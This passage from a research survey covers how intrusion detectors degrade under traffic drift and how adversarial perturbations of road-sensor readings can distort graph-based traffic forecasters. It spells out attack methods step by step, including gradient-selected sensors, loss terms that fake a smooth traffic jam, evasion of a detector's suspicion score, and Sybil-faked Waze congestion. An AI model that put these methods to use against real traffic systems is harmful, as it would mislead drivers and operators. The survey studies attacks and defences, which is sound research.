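| January | none | 0.928 | −0.043 | 0.6% |
| | 1% | 0.407 | 0.065 | 3.7% |
| | 5% | 0.140 | 0.262 | 14.7% |
| | 10% | 0.108 | 0.249 | 18.6% |
| March | none | 0.906 | −0.078 | 0.8% |
| | 1% | 0.224 | 0.712 | 17.7% |
| | 5% | 0.039 | 0.694 | 26.8% |
| | 10% | 0.023 | 0.693 | 26.8% |

Calibration improved greatly on both captures, but MCC reached only 0.26 on the January capture and 0.71 on the March one. A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell attacks from benign traffic. For example, when 97% of flows are attacks, a model that gives every flow a 97% probability of being an attack is perfectly calibrated.

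The difference between the captures probably comes from how well the forest ranked the flows. Platt scaling can move the boundary between "benign" and "attack" along the ranking, but hardly changes the ranking. The preprint's measure of ranking is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over both classes. It was about 0.87 on the March capture, even before recalibration, so a better boundary was enough. On the January capture it was about 0.54, and no boundary could help much. An operator who monitored only the calibration error would see a recovery in both cases.

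Even the better result would be hard to use. After recalibration on 1% of the March capture, the forest caught roughly 98% of attacks, judging from the scores, but it also flagged 17.7% of benign flows. On a network with a million benign flows a day, that rate would produce 177,000 false alarms daily. The recalibration also needed correct labels for about 12,000 flows.

The test can't separate drift from a change of task, a limitation noted in the preprint. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contains several kinds of attack and ordinary office traffic, whereas CIC-DDoS2019 consists almost entirely of floods. Among benign and DDoS flows, the benign share fell from about 38% to 3%. That change alone could produce a Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap of at most 0.35 in any feature. The largest gap was 0.79, so the flows within at least one class must also differ between the data sets. The same institute produced both data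 sets with the same software, so moving to an unrelated network could be harder still.

*Feature Selection Versus Feature Extraction* reports that changing the test protocol lowered the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over 100 configurations from 0.638 to 0.196 on TON-IoT, a data set from connected devices. The best classifier also depended on the protocol.

### Ten years of honeypot traffic

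Traffic captured over a week or two can't show how a model's accuracy changes over the years. In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) used traffic recorded between November 2006 and December 2015 at Kyoto University, where 348 decoy computers called honeypots attracted attackers. They trained detectors on normal traffic from 2006–2010 and tested them on separate flows from the same years and on flows from two later periods. For comparison, they trained ordinary classifiers on labelled attacks. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

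| Model | Training data | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD (a sphere around normal features) | normal | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.345 |
| Local outlier factor | normal | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.350 |
| Isolation Forest | normal | 0.861 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| Transformer that predicts hidden features | normal | 0.845 | 0.861 | 0.282 |
| Autoencoder | normal | 0.810 | 0.441 | 0.200 |
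| Random Forest | normal and attacks | 0.958 | 0.946 | 0.462 |
| XGBoost | normal and attacks | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.387 |

By 2014–2015, every model in the table scored below 0.5, meaning it usually rated attacks as more normal than actual normal traffic. Dragoi and colleagues found that late attacks resembled early normal traffic, while late normal traffic had become very different. One likely cause is that the share of traffic from DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, rose from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014.

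The drop was sudden rather than gradual. On the full data, the transformer's AUROC was 0.908 in 2011, 0.904 in 2012 and 0.867 in 2013, then 0.241 in 2014 and 0.388 in 2015. The earlier declines in the table are less certain because some depend on the researchers' choice to sort three features, such as the number of bytes, into bins. Without the bins, only the collapse after 2013 remained. Over the three periods, the autoencoder then scored 0.896, 0.868 and 0.308, and the Isolation Forest scored 0.944, 0.951 and 0.328.

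More training data didn't prevent the collapse. A transformer trained on 2006 and 2007 had an AUROC of 0.286 on 2014 data, and one trained on all years up to 2010 had 0.212. The researchers tried to fix this by training a new model each year, partly on the previous model's predictions. This improved AUROC by about 3 points on average over the test years, but the final model still scored only 0.231 on 2014.

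Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so the organisers added a separate mail and DNS server and labelled all its traffic normal. A change on that one machine could look like a change in normal traffic as a whole. The study shows that a detector with an AUROC above 0.9 can fall below chance within a few years, but not how often this happens on ordinary networks.

### Eighteen years on a backbone link

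*MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) uses ordinary traffic from a cable link between Japan and the United States, recorded for 15 minutes a day. It turns the recordings into flows and takes about three million from each of three months, January 2011, January 2016 and January 2021. A Random Forest trained and tested on the same month had an AUROC of about 0.90 for each of the three months, compared with 0.9999 on CIC-IDS2017.

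When the test month was from 2021, the forest's AUROC fell to 0.61 after training on data from 2011 and to 0.55 after training on data from 2016. The more recent data gave the worse result, so the age of the training data alone doesn't determine how badly a model does. The AUROC of a network with convolutional and LSTM layers fell less, from 0.89 to 0.79 after training on the 2011 data.

Jardim Neto and Marcondes, in *Evaluating Lightweight Transformers for Network Intrusion Detection under Temporal Drift*, used MAWIFlow data from every year between 2007 and 2024. They used forward chaining, which imitates an operator who retrains regularly:

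1. Train on all the data from 2007 up to some year.
2. Test on the last part of those training years, which the model has not seen, and on every later year.
3. Move the training cut-off forward by a year and repeat.
4. For each gap between training and testing, take the median F1 on attacks.

They then averaged F1 over the first one, three and five years after training. Subtracting these averages from each other gives a separate figure for each period:

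| Model | Flows received | Up to 1 year | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Plain network | 1 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Convolution and LSTM | 16 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Small Transformer | 16 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The Transformer clearly led in the first year, but by the last period its lead over XGBoost had nearly disappeared, and XGBoost had overtaken the LSTM network. The Transformer beat the other three models in all five runs with different random seeds, though no pairwise difference was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The ranking also changed when the models were trained on only the most recent one to three years. Jardim Neto and Marcondes didn't test a Transformer that receives a single flow, so they can't tell whether its lead came from receiving a sequence of flows or from its architecture.

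F1 also changes when the share of attacks does. In this sample, attacks made up 2.1% of flows in 2017 and 86.3% in 2023. A model that flagged every flow would have an F1 of 0.04 in 2017 and 0.93 in 2023. Some of the decline in the table could therefore come from the mix of traffic rather than from outdated models. Schraven and colleagues later ran the same kind of test with equal numbers of benign and attack flows, and retuned each model for every training period. Jardim Neto and Marcondes report that XGBoost scored 0.752 for the first year in that version, compared with 0.377 in theirs, and that it slightly beat the LSTM network.

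A high score on a random split can also come from a high share of attacks in the data. Jardim Neto and Marcondes randomly split CICIoT2023, a data set of attacks on connected devices, and all four models had an F1 above 0.98. But 97.7% of the flows are attacks, so labelling every flow as an attack would give an F1 of 0.988, almost the same as the Transformer's 0.989.

The labels in MAWIFlow, which no person checked, are another source of doubt. Four older detectors, each run with three settings, raised alarms, and a program combined the results. Schraven and colleagues labeled a flow as an attack if it matched any alarm, including those the program had rejected. A model trained on these labels learns to reproduce the older detectors' output, so its score could drop because those detectors behaved differently on newer traffic.

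### What each split can show

Each way of splitting the data answers a different question about deployment:

| Test data | What a good score can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Random flows | The features separate the known attacks in this recording | Performance on another session, even of the same attack |
| Whole conversations | The model doesn't depend on having seen the same conversation | Performance on another session, if an attack spans many conversations |
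| Later flows of each class | Known attacks remain recognisable later in the recording | Performance on new attacks, or after months of change |
| All flows after a date | The model copes with the new attacks and changes in that period | Which kind of change it would fail on |
| A held-out attack family | The model notices an attack unlike those in training | Whether benign traffic will cause more false alarms later |
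| Later years | The model lasts until the next retraining on this network | Performance on another network |
| Another network | The model works beyond the place where it trained | How long it will keep working there |

A low score after a chronological split can be hard to interpret because it may reflect new attacks, changes in known traffic, a different share of attacks or the model's inability to name a class it wasn't trained on. Researchers can separate these causes by reporting results for known and new attacks separately and scoring only whether the model flags each flow. They should also set the threshold on benign traffic from before the split and report the false-alarm rate after it, because an operator has to choose a threshold before the later traffic arrives.

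## Road-traffic forecasting models under attack

Road traffic also changes over time, and attackers can tamper with traffic readings. A road-traffic forecaster predicts speeds or traffic volumes from recent sensor readings. The sensors are often wire loops under the road surface that register passing vehicles. They form a graph, where each sensor is a node and edges join sensors on nearby or connected roads. The model usually receives the last 12 readings from every sensor, taken five minutes apart, and predicts the next 12. Researchers measure its mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between the forecast and the true value.

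Most of the attack studies use data from California: PEMS-BAY (speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area), METR-LA (speeds from 207 sensors in Los Angeles County) and PEMS-D4 (vehicle counts from 307 sensors).

A road-traffic forecasting model outputs a number, so there are no class logits from which to compute MSP or energy. But a sensor's readings can be checked against those of its neighbours, which isn't possible with a single network flow. If one sensor reports 20 mph and those just before and after it report 65, either the sensor is wrong or something has happened on that stretch of road. Forecasts are also harder to attack than network traffic models, because anyone can send packets, but changing a forecast requires tampering with sensors or their data. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, notes that electromagnetic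 signals can make a loop register a nonexistent vehicle or miss a real one without physical contact.

### One attack step by step

Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, limit both the size of the change and the number of sensors. In their main test, the attacker has the model but can't know the future traffic, which an ordinary attack would need to measure the error. The attack goes as follows:

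1. Run the model on earlier readings, and use its forecast plus a little random noise as a stand-in for the true future.
2. Use gradients to measure how strongly each sensor's readings affect the error, and pick the top 10% of sensors. The choice can differ from one moment to the next.
3. Run PGD on those sensors only. With speeds rescaled to between 0 and 1, each of five steps moves a reading by 0.1, and the total change can't exceed 0.5.
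4. Give the altered readings to the forecaster.

The paper calls such changes imperceptible to humans, but the budget allows changes of up to half the full range. If speeds run from 0 to 80 mph, a reading can change by up to 40 mph.

The error then spreads because each layer of the model mixes a sensor's values with those of its neighbours. Suppose sensors A, B and C lie in a row, all with a true speed of 60 mph, and each layer replaces a sensor's value with the average of itself and its neighbours. If the attacker sets A to 30, the first layer gives 45, 50 and 60, and the second gives 47.5, 51.7 and 55. The value for C is now wrong, although the attacker altered neither C nor its neighbour B. Errors can also spread through time, because many forecasting models use each prediction as input for the next.

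Liu, Liu and Jiang prove an upper limit on the squared change in the output of layer L:

(λβC)^(2L) · ε² · η

where C is the largest number of neighbours of any sensor, η is the number of altered sensors, ε is the budget, and λ and β depend on the model's weights and activation function. Doubling the number of sensors doubles the limit, and doubling the budget quadruples it. The actual damage may be far smaller.

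### From one sensor to a tenth of the network

In *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021) altered the readings of a single sensor. They searched for the sensor that would push the most forecasts off by more than 5 km/h, and limited the change to 15 km/h because variation of that size is common in real traffic. On speeds from 200 Californian sensors, the attack raised the percentage error of three forecasters by 15% to 17% of its original value, so an error of 5% would become about 5.8%. The average rise was small, but the error grew by more than 30% for about a tenth of the sensors. Random noise of the same size on the same sensor raised the average error by only about 2%.

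The 2022 attack did much more damage with far more access. On PEMS-BAY, it tripled the MAE of Graph WaveNet, a widely used forecaster, from 1.98 to 6.13 mph. The paper's headline figure is 67.8% because it divides the increase by the error after the attack. An attack built on a substitute model still raised the MAE to 4.56 mph. On METR-LA, the best version of the attack raised the MAE by only 25%. Selecting sensors carefully added little, since random selection on PEMS-BAY still raised the MAE to 5.90 mph.

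### Adversarial training of forecasters

Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, trained forecasters on attacked readings. They found that altering 80% of the sensors during training worked worse than altering 10%, apparently because the model overfitted. Their method, RDAT, therefore alters 10% of the sensors at a time, and a second network learns to pick the ones that make the error largest. An extra loss term keeps the forecaster close to its previous version so that it stays robust to earlier attacks. The table shows the MAE of Graph WaveNet before and after the strongest attack, which altered 20% of the sensors with the same budget of 0.5.

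| Training | PEMS-BAY, clean | PEMS-BAY, attacked | PEMS-D4, clean | PEMS-D4, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.78 | 7.82 | 22.4 | 106.2 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1.89 | 2.20 | 23.7 | 28.1 |
| RDAT | 1.80 | 2.09 | 24.4 | 27.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from ordinary adversarial training. The further gain from RDAT is smaller than the spread in results across five runs of ordinary adversarial training.

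### An attack that imitates congestion

In July 2026, Zhang argued that these reassuring results depend on an unrealistic attacker. Earlier studies let the attacker alter sensors all over a city and measured the average error across the network. A real attacker would more likely control a few sensors and target one route, for example to make drivers avoid it. The network average would obscure such an attack, since a 20 mph rise in error at five of the 325 sensors in PEMS-BAY raises the average by only 0.3 mph.

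Zhang also replaced the fixed budget. The new attack picks a connected stretch of five sensors, alters them and their immediate neighbours, and minimises

(distance between the forecast and a fake traffic jam) + 0.02 · (total change) + 1.0 · R_space + 0.3 · R_time

R_space adds up the gaps between each reading and the average at neighbouring sensors. R_time adds up |x_t − 2x_(t−1) + x_(t−2)| over successive readings x. A steady slowdown of 60, 50, 40 mph adds nothing to R_time, while a sudden one of 60, 60, 40 adds 20. The attack therefore favours a smooth slowdown that neighbouring sensors share. The attacker doesn't need to know the true future, because they choose the jam.

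The tests covered five forecasters and all three data sets, and gave the attacker full access to the model and any defence. The next table shows the published MAEs at the five target sensors, averaged over the five forecasters. "Matched training" means adversarial training on the same attack, and VetTraffic is Zhang's own defence.

| Data set | No defence | RDAT | Matched training | VetTraffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
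| PEMS-BAY (mph) | 52.3 | 45.3 | 17.3 | 14.4 |
| METR-LA (mph) | 47.1 | 44.5 | 32.4 | 29.0 |
| PEMS-D4 (vehicles per 5 minutes) | 80.6 | 75.3 | 27.9 | 25.2 |

Some of the errors for undefended models are too large to be realistic. One model had a mean absolute error of 105 mph on METR-LA. If true speeds lie between 0 and 80 mph, some of its forecasts must have been below −25 mph or above 105 mph, and a simple range check would catch those.

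### What the re-examination changes

The results confirm that altering a few sensors can cause large errors in a model's forecasts, and that attacks computed on a substitute model still work, though less well. They also confirm that adversarial training helps against the kind of attack used in training.

Adversarial training with RDAT does not make forecasters robust in general. Against the new attack, it was worse than no defence in five of the 15 combinations of model and data set. Zhang calls it nearly useless, which is too strong for one forecaster, STTN. RDAT cut STTN's error from 40.2 to 20.4 mph on PEMS-BAY. On PEMS-D4 it cut the error from 36.9 to 13.6, a better result than either matched training or VetTraffic achieved.

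The studies seem to disagree about which sensors to attack, but they measured damage differently. The 2021 study measured it across the whole network, where a well-connected sensor's neighbours may dilute the change. Attacking the sensor with the most neighbours was a poor choice there, raising the error by about 5% instead of 15%. Zhang's 2026 study measured the error at the altered sensors, and choosing those with the most neighbours did best in three of four tests with an ordinary bounded attack. An attacker who wants to affect only one route gains little from an elaborate search for sensors.

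### Detecting altered readings

VetTraffic adds a detector to a forecaster that has already undergone matched training. The detector computes how much each sensor's reading differs from those of its upstream and downstream neighbours, and how abruptly the reading changes. A small network, trained on example attacks in which the altered sensors are labelled, turns these quantities into a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

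VetTraffic passes the score and the gaps in the readings to the forecaster as extra information. Zhang argues against the simplest alternative, filtering out suspicious readings and filling the gaps from neighbouring sensors, because it discards real information and fails if the attacker has altered the neighbours too. The forecaster's weights stay fixed, and training changes only the detector and the part that connects it to the forecaster.

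In one example from PEMS-BAY, the attacker lowered speed readings from 68.7 to 58.6 mph when the true speed was 68.1 mph. The forecast was 31 mph without a defence, 53.9 mph with matched training and 60.3 mph with VetTraffic. A five-mile trip takes 4.4 minutes at the true speed, but would take 9.7, 5.6 and 5.0 minutes at these forecast speeds, respectively.

VetTraffic beat matched training in 13 of the 15 combinations, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. However, the remaining errors are large. On PEMS-BAY, forecasts for such stretches were off by about 2 mph without an attack and by 14.4 mph under attack, even with VetTraffic.

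Zhang concludes that detection generalises to new attacks but adversarial training does not. The evidence is weak, because the new attack was the same one spread over a wider area. When it reached sensors three links away instead of one, one forecaster's error on PEMS-BAY rose from 13.7 to 34.8 mph with matched training, and from 12.6 to 32.8 mph with VetTraffic.

An attacker who also tried to keep the suspicion score low raised VetTraffic's error with Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY from 11.9 to 13.6 mph, compared with 14.2 for matched training. This small rise removes about three quarters of VetTraffic's advantage. The error kept growing with more PGD steps, from 5.1 after 10 steps to 23.8 after 80. This is good evidence that the defence doesn't merely hide its gradients, but the main results use only 40 steps, so they understate the error that an attacker who uses more could cause.

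### Telling an attack from an accident

Accidents and road closures are also rare and abrupt, and forecasts depend most on the unusual readings they produce. A drift test that compares windows would react to both accidents and attacks. Zhang reports that VetTraffic flagged none of the slowest quarter of clean inputs but 62% to 100% of attacks, with AUROCs of at least 0.996. That test mostly covers ordinary congestion, which the model has seen many times. After a crash, traffic can stop at one sensor while flowing freely at the next one downstream, and the detector treats that kind of gap as suspicious. Zhang acknowledges that the detector could flag a genuine event.

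Neighbouring sensors can help identify faulty ones. Bachechi, Rollo and Po (2022), in *Detection and Classification of Sensor Anomalies for Simulating Urban Traffic Scenarios*, used data from the Italian city of Modena. They treated an anomaly as a real event if correlated sensors also showed an anomaly within about half an hour, or if at least two other sensors within 1,500 metres did, and otherwise as a fault. Removing the anomalies classed as faults made a traffic simulation more accurate on average, but they had no record of which anomalies were real events.

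This rule works because faults usually affect one sensor at a time. An attacker who altered three neighbouring sensors together, as in the imitation of congestion, would pass as a real event, while a real accident near an isolated sensor would count as a fault. Ordinary faults also complicate detection. A report for Caltrans, California's transport agency, describes loops that detect vehicles in the next lane or count one vehicle twice.

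*Online transportation network cyber-attack detection based on stationary sensor data* (Sun, Luo and Chen, 2023) tested a detector on simulated traffic in Chattanooga, Tennessee, that included accidents. The simulated attackers put fake slow vehicles on a navigation map, and the detector looked for the resulting diversions in road-sensor readings. With crashes and bad weather included, an LSTM autoencoder trained only on attack-free traffic had an F1 of 94.3% and a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, or about four false alarms a day at one test every five minutes. The training data also included crashes and bad weather, so these were not new to the detector. The method assumes that the road sensors have not been tampered with, so it can't be relied on when an attacker alters them.

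A second source, such as cameras, phones or accident reports, could settle many doubtful cases, but only if the attacker can't control both sources. Attackers can forge some of these. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) describes how researchers used software posing as many phones to create a fake traffic jam on Waze, a navigation app. The jam appeared within five minutes and lasted for the whole test. Fake accidents reported to Waze also showed up on Google Maps. Attackers can also mislead a system by replaying genuine old readings, as in the attack on traffic-light controllers that *Secure Traffic Lights* (2020) examines.

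### What researchers have tested

The attack studies from 2021 to 2023 tested forecasters, not OOD detectors. VetTraffic is a detector that was tested against adaptive attacks, but it was trained on labelled attacks, so its results don't show how well a detector trained only on normal traffic would do. The autoencoder in the Chattanooga study is closer to an OOD detector, but its attackers didn't try to evade it.

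Other studies of unfamiliar traffic do not include an attacker. *Uncertainty Quantification for Image-based Traffic Prediction across Cities* (2023) flags traffic as unusual when a forecaster's uncertainty is high compared with its uncertainty on training data. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) reports AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar cities, weather and manoeuvres, but its models predict the paths of individual vehicles. According to *A General ReLearner* (2026), much of the research on distribution shift in traffic forecasting tries to keep forecasts accurate under shift rather than detect it. None of these studies shows whether an OOD detector attached to a road-traffic forecaster would withstand an attacker who alters readings to evade it.
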